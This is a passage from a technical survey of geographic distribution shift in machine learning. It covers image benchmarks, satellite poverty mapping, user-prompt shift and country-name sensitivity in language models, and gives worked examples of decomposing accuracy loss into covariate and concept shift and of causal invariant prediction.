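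Developers often clean web data by keeping only the image-text pairs that an existing model rates as a good match. This filtering improved results on standard Western tests but worsened them on culturally diverse ones.

More training data did clearly help the medium model identify where Dollar Street photographs came from. Given ten labelled examples per place, it was right 41.7% of the time after training on 100 billion pairs, compared with 35.9% after 10 billion. But its income gap did not shrink, so a model can evidently learn more about where a photograph comes from without getting better at naming what a poor household owns.

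### Missing objects and changed labels

The income gap on Dollar Street is about ten times the regional gap on GeoDE, partly because the two tests cover different objects. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) listed the 100 rarest objects they could identify in Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the class lists of seven well-known image collections. Open Images, with almost 20,000 classes, had 61 of them and ImageNet had 8, while 34 were in none of the seven. GeoDE, which has 40 common classes, had none of the 100, so it cannot detect failures on these objects.

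This is good evidence that labelled collections lack coverage, but weaker evidence about models trained on web text, because a web caption can include the word "calabash" even if no class list does.

Nwatu and colleagues also found many labels that don't describe the object in the picture. In Malawi, a photograph labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which the family uses to clean their teeth. In Togo, charcoal appears under "stove". On average, 38% of the photographs in a topic showed an object that did not match the topic's name. The researchers used language models to name most of the objects and to judge the mismatches, so some of that 38% may be model errors.

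Some of the 30-point gap is likely to come from how the models are scored. Researchers often test models on Dollar Street by pairing its topics with ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues pair 96 topics this way, and *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs "washing clothes/cleaning" with washing machine, "drinking water" with water bottle and "medication" with medicine cabinet. If a family washes its clothes in a basin, a model that recognises the basin is marked wrong. Such cases are probably more common in poor homes, which would widen the gap.

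An experiment with different wording supports this. Nwatu and colleagues had CLIP, an older model of the same general kind, search for photographs by an object's function ("an object that cleans dishes and utensils") instead of its name ("dishwasher"). They measured recall, the share of a topic's photographs that the search finds. The recall gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points with a SigLIP 2 model. Nobody retrained either model, so better coverage in the training data cannot explain the improvement. The models could already match many of these photographs to the right function, but searching by name missed them.

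The new wording lowered recall overall, because a description such as "a means to clean oneself" also brings up cleaning equipment. Prompts that gave both the name and the function worked better, with marked gains for poorer homes and slight losses for richer ones. Rewording helps if the test is about what an object is for, but if someone needs to know whether a family owns a refrigerator, a pot that keeps food cool is the wrong answer, even though it serves the same function.

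### Poverty and land use from satellite images

Satellite images cover every country, but many countries seldom carry out the surveys that measure wealth and other things researchers want to estimate from the images. A model trained where surveys exist could make these estimates elsewhere. Two tasks in WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests for distribution shift, resemble this use. In PovertyMap, a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images and is tested on countries excluded from its training data. The correct answers come from household surveys of what families own. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies the use of a building or piece of land into one of 62 categories.

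Building styles, street plans, terrain and seasons all change how the same land use looks from above, as do the sensors and recording conditions. These are mostly problems of coverage. When the task is to predict poverty, the relationship between what the image shows and how poor people are can also change. A metal roof might be a sign of wealth in a country where most roofs are thatch, but not where every roof is metal. The survey answers can also differ in what they measure if the same possessions indicate a different standard of living, or if the survey took place years before the image.

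Wealth is hard to judge from photographs of homes. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) sorted Dollar Street photographs into income levels on a global scale, then used a vision-language model to filter out unsuitable ones. The filter removed 87% of the middle- and high-income photographs, and the paper notes that models tend to mistake such homes for poorer ones. A panel of five models would have rejected almost all of the same income photographs, and the pattern held for frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These models have very broad training data, so missing coverage is not an obvious explanation. The paper suggests that signs of wealth differ between regions, though some photographs may contain too little information.

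If the loss depends on how different two places are, it should be possible to predict it before using a model abroad. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, attempted this for FMoW, GeoDE and a collection of Flickr photographs from 62 countries. For each pair of countries they trained one model in the first and another in the second, tested both in the second, and calculated the relative loss:

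(accuracy of foreign model − accuracy of home model) / accuracy of home model

As in the anaemia study, the home model shows how hard the task is in that country.

They then measured the distance between the two countries' data with a method called optimal transport. Each image is a point, and similar images lie close together. The method finds the cheapest way to move all of one country's points onto the other's:

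distance = min Σ πᵢⱼ · c(i, j)

Here πᵢⱼ is the share of the data that moves from image i to image j, c(i, j) is the cost of that move, and the minimum is over all ways of matching the two sets. The cost can depend on how much the images differ in appearance, location, or both. The researchers compared locations using either distance on the globe or GeoCLIP, a model that learned from geotagged Flickr photographs which places look alike. The table shows how closely the ranking of country pairs by distance matched their ranking by loss, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

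| Dataset | Appearance | GeoCLIP location | Both | Distance on the globe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr photographs | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| GeoDE photographs | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Geographic distance is a poor guide to choosing source countries. Canada is the best single source by every measure for a model that has to work in the United States, but for Brazil the method picks France and Portugal as well as Argentina and Colombia. GeoDE's correlations are low, perhaps because its objects look fairly similar everywhere, which leaves less loss to predict.

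These distances use no labels, so they can miss concept shift, as the clinic in the invented example would without diagnoses. On FMoW, even the best distance accounts for only 41% of the variation in loss. Concept shift could explain part of the rest, but so could noise and differences in the amount of training data. Location predicts the satellite losses better than appearance does, possibly because something about a place matters beyond what its images show. A simpler explanation is that the researchers measured appearance with a network trained on ordinary photographs, which may describe satellite images badly.

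Zhang, Betti and colleagues also tested whether broader training data is better when the amount is fixed. With 2,000 Flickr photographs to train on, they compared photographs from one, two or five similar countries with photographs from all the other countries. For China and the United States, training on two or five similar countries worked better than training on the global mixture. Adding more countries to the selection helped for China, made little difference for Brazil and hurt for the United States. When the training set is small, broader coverage can hurt performance because every photograph from an unlike country takes the place of one from a similar country. The case for wider collection still stands, because a country with no close match in the data has no similar photographs to draw on. Benchmark comparisons have tested another possible remedy, algorithms designed to cope with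 unseen domains, on these satellite tasks.

### Prompts from different regions

A language model can have a similar problem when its users differ from the people whose requests it learned from. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took English prompts from WildChat, a public record of conversations with OpenAI's models. The prompts came from Paris, Tokyo, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia, and five American states. For each of these nine places, the researchers tuned three small open models on 5,000 prompts and the answers from OpenAI's models.

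They then had two models answer the same prompts from one place. One model was tuned on data from that place and the other on data from elsewhere, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The model tuned elsewhere lost 88% of the comparisons, won 1% and tied 9%. A 14-billion-parameter model did no better than a 7-billion-parameter one. The 88% doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, so the losses could have been narrow.

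Geography also seems unlikely to explain most of these losses. When the researchers instead grouped users by how early they had started using the service and how often they wrote, outside models lost 87% of comparisons, even though prompts from different groups were far more alike than prompts from different places. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the groups averaged 0.61 and the places 0.05. Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar, at 0.54, but models still lost 77% of comparisons between them. If regional differences caused the losses, the losses should have been much smaller where prompts were more alike.

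Seegmiller and Preum measured how similar random samples of prompts are (0.96), but not how often a model tuned on one random sample loses to a model tuned on another. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the 88% is due to the region.

Individual users may explain much of the gap between the local and outside models. Some people in WildChat send the same template repeatedly, and the researchers found one such template several times in a small sample they checked by hand. Splitting the data by place or user group can put one person's prompts in both the local training set and the test set. The local model would then have learned from that person's prompts, while the outside model would not. A fairer test would keep all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set.

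The study doesn't show whether broader tuning data would help, because it didn't include a model tuned on all nine places together. Developers of large commercial models also don't tune them on 5,000 prompts from a single city, as was done here, so the results apply better to a small model that a company has adapted to its own customers and then offers in a new market.

### Changing only the name of the country

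Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, tested two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, on screening for chronic kidney disease. They gave the models written descriptions of people from a community survey in Bangladesh. Each description listed nine features, such as age group, diabetes and high blood pressure. They kept the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly, 65 of whom had the disease. They then replaced "Bangladesh" with each of 25 other countries and left everything else unchanged.

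Qwen3 still detected all 65 cases when the prompt named India, China or Spain, but it detected 51 for Afghanistan and 50 for Norway or Iceland. Mistral never missed more than two cases, but when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates, it wrongly diagnosed the disease in 20 of the 91 healthy people. Because the researchers had kept only people whom the models had classified correctly at the start, a new country name could lower the score but not raise it. It might have corrected some mistakes among the people they left out.

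A country's name can be medically relevant, as malaria in the anaemia study shows, so a good model might reasonably change its answer based on it. But Qwen3's changes don't follow how common kidney disease is in each country. The disease is relatively common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, yet Qwen3 detected only 53 to 55 cases when given those countries' names.

The experiment measures how sensitive a model is to the country's name, not how well it transfers between populations, because every patient is still from Bangladesh. Norwegian patients would have their own mix of ages and illnesses, their own laboratory methods and their own relationship between features and disease. A model could pass the test perfectly by ignoring the country's name and still predict badly in Norway, while one that changed its answers might do well there if the changes happened to suit Norwegian patients.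 Testing transfer to Norway would require records and confirmed diagnoses from Norwegian patients.

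## How much of the loss comes from different people and how much from different relationships

With confirmed outcomes from both places, researchers can also estimate how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from covariate shift (different people) and how much from concept shift (a different relationship between features and outcome). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest method. It first estimates how the model would perform on the new country's people if the old relationship still held, and then lets the relationship change as well.

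Training data cannot show how features and outcome are related among kinds of people it doesn't include, such as older people when everyone in the data is under 60. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares the relationships in the two places only among kinds of people who are common in both.

### Splitting the loss

Call the training domain P and the new domain Q. R_P(x) is the model's average error in P on cases with features x, and R_Q(x) is its average error in Q on cases with the same features. S is an imaginary shared population, made up mostly of the kinds of people found in both domains. If E_P, E_Q and E_S are averages over the people in each population, the increase in error is the sum of three terms:

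E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle term is the loss from concept shift, because the people stay the same while the relationship changes. In the first and last terms the people change while the relationship stays the same, so both count as covariate shift. Cai and colleagues define the shared population by

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

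where p(x) and q(x) are how common the features x are in each domain. The result is small wherever either one is small. Since S does not exist, they imitate it by reweighting real cases:

1. Measure the model's average error on held-out cases from each domain.
2. Train a second model to guess, from the features alone, which domain a case comes from, using equal numbers from each (or correcting for unequal numbers).
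3. Weight each case from P by its estimated chance of coming from Q, and each case from Q by its estimated chance of coming from P. A case that clearly belongs to its own domain gets a weight near zero.
4. Recalculate the model's average error in each domain with these weights. This gives E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

In the invented clinic example, 20% of people in country A have the feature, and the clinic's rule is wrong for 40% of them and 10% of everyone else. In a new version of country B, 80% of people have the feature, and the rule is wrong for 50% of them and 20% of everyone else. A person with the feature then has an 80% chance of coming from B, and a person without it has a 20% chance. With these weights, half of the shared population has the feature.

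| People | Relationship | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | Country A | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% |
| Shared | Country A | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% |
| Shared | Country B | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35% |
| Country B | Country B | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% |

The error rises by 28 points, of which 18 come from covariate shift (9 + 9) and 10 from concept shift.

Label shift mostly shows up as concept shift in this calculation. In the earlier version of country B that differed from A only in having more disease, the three terms are 3.5, 25.5 and −11 points, even though the disease produces the feature just as often as in A. Cai and colleagues point out that the formula can use the outcome in place of the features. The middle term for that country would then be zero.

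### Where the two populations do not overlap

People who are common in the new domain but rare in the old one have little weight in S, so the errors on them go into the last term. That term counts as covariate shift partly by convention. The model may do badly on these people because it saw too few of them, or because the relationship between features and outcome is different for them too, and the training domain has too few of them to tell which. If the two populations have no feature values in common, the decomposition is invalid.

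Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address the same gap in the theory. Earlier definitions average the difference between the two domains' relationships over the people of one domain. Chen and Xia show that this average can take arbitrary values if the other domain has no similar people. Their measure uses optimal transport, the method Zhang, Betti and colleagues used to compare countries' photographs, to pair people in one domain with similar people in the other. It then averages the difference in outcomes within pairs.

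This measure is defined even without overlap, but it does not isolate a change in the relationship. In the version of country B that had only covariate shift, matching the two populations requires pairing 60% of people with someone who has a different value of the feature. The disease risks in those pairs are 10% and 60%, so in its simplest form the measure is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even though P(Y|X) is identical in the two countries.

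### Concept shift between states and cities

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has seven main settings with 169 pairs of a training domain and a new domain. The table shows results for the pair they chose to illustrate each setting, using XGBoost, one of the decision-tree methods from the anaemia study.

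| Prediction | Training domain → new domain | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income is at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Has public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
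| Traffic accident is severe | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Has public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income is at least $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair by sampling mostly younger people for training and mostly older people for testing, because covariate shift was prominent in their natural data only between years. They also picked the examples to cover a range of shifts, so the table is not a typical sample. Their summary figures cover only pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In the introduction, they attribute the loss mainly to concept shift in 80% of these pairs, but they later report that concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87% of them.

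To compare these settings with the usual benchmarks, the same team used relative regret:

relative regret = (error of the foreign model in the new domain / lowest possible error there) − 1

The lowest possible error is the error of the best model of the same type for the new domain. Relative regret therefore excludes any loss that arises only because outcomes are harder to predict there. The clinic's rule had an error of 34% in each of the three original versions of country B. Its relative regret is 70% under label shift, 31% under concept shift, and zero under covariate shift, where no local rule does better.

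Researchers often test robustness by training a model on one demographic group and testing it on another, using datasets such as Adult, a set of census records. Liu and colleagues did this for five common datasets, training on the largest group (white men, in Adult) and testing on the smallest (non-white women). Relative regret was small, meaning that the model performed nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model available for that group. Relative regret was generally larger when a model was trained in one place and tested in another. A method that does well on the usual demographic tests may therefore never have been tried on a serious concept shift.

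Puerto Rico shows how large the regret can be. The mix of sexes and races in the data is similar to California's, but 89% of people earn less than $50,000, compared with 59% in California. The Californian model was right about 72% of the time in Puerto Rico, while guessing "under $50,000" for everyone would have been right 89% of the time.

Accuracy in California also predicted accuracy in Puerto Rico poorly. Liu and colleagues trained 22 types of model with 200 settings each, and differences in Californian accuracy accounted for only 19% of the variation in Puerto Rican accuracy. The figure was 84% for the constructed shift between age groups. But this figure is only loosely related to how much of the loss concept shift causes. It was 51% for taxi rides, where concept shift caused the whole loss, and 4% for accidents in Oregon.

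### Newer studies

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the decomposition on a much larger scale, using three of the census tasks and every ordered pair of 51 American domains, or 7,650 pairs in total. Concept shift again made up most of the loss. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the WhyShift paper, reached the same conclusion across eight datasets and 172 pairs.

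The three papers are not independent evidence, because they share authors and Zeng and colleagues used the same census survey and decomposition as the original study. Singh and colleagues, a different team, found a more mixed result. They trained a neural network to predict public insurance in Nebraska, and its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana. When they searched for groups with especially large losses, they found that each kind of shift had harmed some group. Concept shift did the most harm in a group of about half the Louisianans, where accuracy fell by 19.4 points. This agrees fairly well with the 62% share in WhyShift for the same two states, but an average can hide two problems that affect different people.

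Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out so much. Local wages or politics, for example, may affect a person's income without appearing in a census record. A photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. Cai and colleagues' decomposition of the satellite land-use task from WILDS supports this. The test images were newer than the training images and came from a different mix of regions. An ordinary network lost about 7 points, almost none of it from concept shift. The mislabelled household objects in Dollar Street show that this does not hold for every set of images.

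### What reweighting can repair

Under covariate shift, the training data may already contain the information the model needs. Weighting each training example in proportion to q(x)/p(x) makes the training set resemble the new population. Cai and colleagues tried this on census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They first trained it on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was right for 69% of the general population. The decomposition attributed almost all of the loss to covariate shift. After they reweighted the sample and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 80%.

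Reweighting fails if the training data have no examples to reweight. When Cai and colleagues trained the model only on people aged 25 or under, 17.2 points of the loss were in the last term, which covers people the model had rarely or never seen. Reweighting couldn't add older people to that sample, so they had to collect new data, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Reweighting cannot fix concept shift either, because it changes how much each example counts but not its outcome. In the concept-shift version of country B, the feature is exactly as common as in A, so every weight is 1 and retraining would give the clinic the same rule.

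Unrecorded variables can defeat the method even where the relationship would be stable if someone had recorded everything. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a limit on how far the reweighted estimate of a model's error can be from the truth:

|bias| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would help to predict the model's errors, C_D how much they would change the weights, and ρ how closely these two effects coincide. The bias is zero if the omitted variables are unrelated to the errors, or if they are distributed the same way in both domains among people with the same recorded features. The available data determine σ and ν, but without labels from the new domain, users have to guess plausible values for C_Y, C_D and ρ by comparison with variables they can observe.

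For a language model, the omitted variables include anything in the text that is lost when the model converts it into numbers. So the relationship can appear to change between two sets of documents even if the text contains everything a human reader would need. This weakens the argument that text, like photographs, is mostly unaffected by concept shift.

*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reports a related failure in two large projects that repeated the same studies at many sites. Prediction intervals that allowed for the observed covariate shift still contained the true result less often than they should have. However, the size of the covariate shift helped to bound the shift that reweighting could not remove.

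Other methods change the features instead of the weights. DANN, a well-known example, trains a network to produce image features that make the training domain hard to distinguish from the new one. On the satellite task, it cut the covariate shift loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 but raised the concept shift loss from about zero to 5.3, so the total barely changed. The images and their correct labels were the same with and without DANN, so the new concept shift came from DANN's features, perhaps because they were too similar for images with different labels.

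Labelled cases from the new domain are the most direct remedy for concept shift. Zeng and colleagues adjusted a neural network with 32 labelled people from the new state and used another 32 to choose its settings. For public insurance, the adjustment raised the F1 score by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. Choosing whom to label may also help. In Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that models of the two places disagreed most about college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled people from this group improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

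### A changed rule or a missing variable

A large middle term may come from a missing variable, like the smokers' unrecorded ages in the lung cancer example, rather than from a change in how the causes of the outcome work. An invented example about benefit rules, which often differ between American states, shows how to tell the two apart.

Suppose a dataset records income but not disability or family circumstances, and among people earning $24,000, 10% have public insurance in state A and 30% in state B. The states might have the same rule, insuring people at this income only if they are disabled, but a different mix of people, with 10% disabled in A and 30% in B. Alternatively, 10% might be disabled in both states, but B has a different rule that also insures parents of young children, who make up another 20%.

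Both explanations produce the same dataset and the same decomposition, but the remedies differ. If both states use the same rule, recording disability in state A would be enough, because a model could learn the rule there and apply it in B. If B has its own rule, recording disability would not help much. Recording who has young children would not help either, because parents in A do not qualify and a model trained there would learn that parenthood makes no difference. Researchers would need labelled cases from B or knowledge of its rules. A model built on the causes of insurance could therefore work well in B if the states share a rule and fail if they do not.

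Cai and colleagues tested the missing-variable case by leaving education out of the data and training a model in West Virginia to predict employment. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the loss to concept shift and about 2 to covariate shift. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. Some of this gain may have come simply from adding a useful predictor, since education affects employment in both states.

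The California model is a less clear case. Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered, because most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. Adding each person's English proficiency reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. They take this as a sign that a missing variable had caused part of the concept shift.

But the improvement doesn't establish that weak English lowers incomes in Puerto Rico. If people with weak English earn less in California, for whatever reason, the model will learn to predict low incomes for them. It will then predict low incomes for much of Puerto Rico, where low incomes are common for other reasons too, so the English column could improve accuracy just by identifying a poorer place. The same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, which fits either explanation. Even with the column, the model was right only about 80% of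 the time in Puerto Rico, less than the 89% from guessing "under $50,000" for everyone.

Differences in record-keeping can also look like concept shift. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients, and accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Their tests identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both the covariate shift and the concept shift. They then checked the data preparation and found that visit counts had been extracted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any group of patients.

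## Why a predictor built on causes should be stable, and when it is not

The invented example about benefit rules illustrates a general argument that a model built on causes will be stable if certain premises hold. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2020) traces this argument to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realised in 1943 that the relationship between an outcome and its causes stays the same when other parts of the system change.

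### The premises

The argument begins by writing the outcome as a function of its causal parents and some noise:

Y = f(parents of Y, ε)

The noise ε stands for everything else that affects the outcome. There are three premises:

1. The function f and the distribution of ε are the same in both countries.
2. The dataset includes every causal parent.
3. No hidden confounder links the parents to the noise, so ε is independent of the parents.

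If all three hold, P(Y|parents) depends only on f and the distribution of ε, so it is the same in both countries. Anything else may differ, including how common the causes are and which symptoms the outcome produces. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and the difficulty is in meeting the premises. He suggests countries as an example of domains, but the first premise is hard to satisfy for countries because it requires that laws, climate and health systems affect the outcome only through the recorded features.

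As with all domain generalisation, nobody can check in advance whether a relationship will hold in a new domain. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) point out in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that training data can show only whether the relationship is the same in all the training domains.

The argument also requires data that contain causes of the outcome. In handwriting recognition and crop mapping, the pixels are effects of the outcome, so a model restricted to causal parents would have no features and could only predict the average. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) studies an intermediate case, in which the raw data are a scrambled version of the causes. It proves that stability across domains is not enough to recover the separate causes, although a model can predict equally well without recovering them. The proof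 assumes that the scrambling is the same in every domain, which a new phone or endoscope would violate.

### The worst-case theorem

A stable prediction need not be an accurate one. The main theorem in favour of causal prediction concerns the worst case. It takes a class of possible domains, finds each rule's largest average squared error in any of them, and picks the rule for which that maximum is smallest:

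minimise over g: the maximum over domains of E[(Y − g(X))²]

Statisticians call the answer a minimax solution. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, considered a linear relationship between the outcome and its causes, and a class of domains that includes interventions of any size on all the features. The causal predictor is then the only minimax solution. Bühlmann gives a similar result, and Bing and colleagues extend it to nonlinear relationships with a short proof:

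1. Suppose an intervention sets every feature to a fixed value, and call the whole combination a. The outcome is then f(a) + ε.
2. A rule g predicts g(a), so its average squared error is (f(a) − g(a))² + Var(ε).
3. For the causal predictor the first term is zero, so its error is Var(ε) for every a.
4. Any other rule differs from f for at least one combination. An intervention that gives everyone that combination makes the rule's error larger than Var(ε).

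The fourth step requires an extreme domain, where everyone has the same features and the rule is wrong for those features. Forcing the features to take set values also cuts the link between a disease and its symptoms, which makes the symptoms useless for prediction. Real countries are seldom like this. In all three tuberculosis datasets, for example, weight loss raised the predicted risk. The theorem shows that the causal predictor has the best guarantee if anything might happen to the features, but not that it will be more accurate in a typical new country.

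### A worked example

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which one can calculate the price of this guarantee. It has two causes of the outcome, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U

X₃ = Y + U₃

X₄ = Y + U₄

In the training country, X₁, X₂ and the three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the new country, the baselines of X₁, X₂ and X₃ each rise by t, while the equations for Y and X₄ stay the same. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this kind of shift with skin cancer, where one symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone and a second may not.

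A model that uses only the causal parents predicts X₁ + X₂. It misses by U, so its average squared error is 1 in both countries.

Adding X₄ helps because X₄ − X₁ − X₂ equals U + U₄, which is a noisy measurement of the part that the causes leave unexplained. The two terms have the same variance, so the best guess of U is half of their sum. The prediction becomes

X₁ + X₂ + ½(X₄ − X₁ − X₂) = (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2

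Its error is (U − U₄)/2, which has a mean square of (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Neither U nor U₄ depends on t, so the mean squared error is also the same in both countries.

With X₃ as well, the model has two noisy measurements of U, and its best guess is a third of their sum. The prediction is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3. In the new country, X₃ is higher by t for a reason that has nothing to do with U, so the model misses by (U − U₃ − U₄ − t)/3. The average squared error is

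(1 + 1 + 1 + t²)/9 = 1/3 + t²/9

| Features | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal parents only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parents and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with all four features is the best of the three until t²/9 reaches 1/6, at t = 1.22, and it beats the parents-only model until t²/9 reaches 2/3, at t = 2.45. X₃ improves predictions when the countries are similar, but the error from a change in its baseline grows with the square of that change. The changes in X₁ and X₂ add no error, because all three models respond correctly to a change in the causes.

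X₃ is still as informative in the new country. A model trained there would have an error of 1/3 at any t, because it would learn the new baseline and subtract it. Kostin and colleagues then ask how many labelled local cases would be enough to choose between the models.

The parents-only model is never the best of the three here. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows interventions on every feature and this example has none on X₄. If the baseline of X₄ also rose by t, the second model's error would be 1/2 + t²/4, which is more than 1 once t exceeds 1.41.

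The example also shows how far the worst case can be from the average. If t is 1 in nine countries and 6 in a tenth, the model with all four features has an average error of 0.83 across the ten, lower than the parents-only model's 1. But its error in the tenth country is 4.33. A hospital there would prefer the parents-only model, while an organisation that cares about the average would prefer the model with all four features.

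Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe a case where a model that uses only the invariant features also does better on average. The outcome affects one symptom, and the size and direction of that effect vary at random from country to country. If the effect averages zero, a model that pools the training data and uses every feature has a larger expected error in new countries than the invariant model. If the average is not zero, this still holds when the effect varies enough. With only a few training countries, the effect may happen to have the same direction in all of them, and the pooled model then learns to rely on the symptom.

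### When the outcome's own baseline changes

Kostin and colleagues keep the equation for Y fixed in their example. The following extension is not in their paper. It breaks the first premise by adding a constant c to the outcome in the new country, and sets t to 0 so that nothing else changes:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U + c

The parents-only model still predicts X₁ + X₂, so it now misses by U + c. The second model measures U + c through X₄ and corrects for half of it, which leaves (U + c − U₄)/2. The third model corrects for two thirds, which leaves (U + c − U₃ − U₄)/3. Squaring and averaging gives these errors:

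| Features | Formula | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal parents only | 1 + c² | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Parents and X₄ | 1/2 + c²/4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + c²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The ranking never changes, and the parents-only model's performance drops the most. X₃ and X₄ rise along with the outcome, so they contain information about its new baseline that the causes lack. Malaria may raise the baseline for anaemia in this way. A model that predicts anaemia from diet alone would miss the extra cases that malaria causes, but a symptom such as fatigue would be common in those cases too.

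A change in the strength of a cause has much the same effect. If the effect of X₁ on the outcome rises from 1 to 1 + b, then bX₁ replaces c. Each formula in the table still holds, with c² replaced by b² times the average of X₁² in the new country.

A new country may also change both the outcome and a symptom. If Y's baseline rises by c and X₃'s own baseline rises by t, the error of the model with all four features is

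1/3 + (c − t)²/9

The two changes partly cancel if they go in the same direction and add up if they go in opposite directions. With c = 1, the parents-only model has an error of 2 and beats the model with all four features only if t is above 4.87 or below −2.87. These thresholds depend on how precisely the symptoms track the outcome. If the symptoms were noisier, the four-feature model would give them less weight, so including them would bring less benefit and less risk.

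Some of the concept shift in the census studies may come from outcomes changing in this way. If so, keeping only the causes would discard the features that could reveal the change. Some of the shift may instead come from missing variables, which violate a different premise.

### Missing causes and hidden confounders

Suppose the equation for Y is the same in both countries but the dataset omits X₂. A model based on the one recorded cause predicts X₁ and misses by X₂ + U. In the new country, where X₂ is higher by t, its error is 2 + t², so the error is unstable even though the model uses only a true cause. Adding X₄ reduces the error to 2/3 + t²/9, because X₄ reflects the missing cause along with everything else that affects the outcome. Invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for stable features, also selects X₁ alone in Kostin and colleagues' example when the two training countries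 differ only in X₁.

Adding X₃ too can help or hurt. If its baseline rises by t, as in the original example, the error is 2/5 + t²/25. If its baseline falls by t, the error is 2/5 + 9t²/25. In the first case, the change in the symptom happens to offset part of the error from the missing cause.

The omitted X₂ was at least unrelated to X₁. A hidden confounder creates a further problem, because it affects the recorded cause as well as the outcome. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, observe that an intervention on X can then change P(Y|X), even though the way in which X affects Y is the same. A small invented case shows how. Let H be a hidden variable, and let H and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1:

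X = H + V

Y = X + H + U

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal predictor is X. But people with a high X also tend to have a high H, which raises Y too. In the training data, each extra unit of X therefore goes with 1.5 extra units of Y, and ordinary training gives the predictor 1.5X. In the training country this predictor is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 1.5 compared with 2 for the causal predictor. If a new country raises X by s for a reason unrelated to H, the error of 1.5X becomes 1.5 + s²/4, while the causal predictor's error stays at 2. The causal predictor is therefore more accurate when s is above about 1.41.

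"A model built on causes" can therefore mean two things. The first kind is trained as usual on the causal features, which gives 1.5X here and is not stable. The second kind is stable and uses the causal effect of X, which the developer has to estimate, for instance from an experiment. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the second kind is a minimax solution if at least one of the possible interventions makes X independent of the hidden variables.

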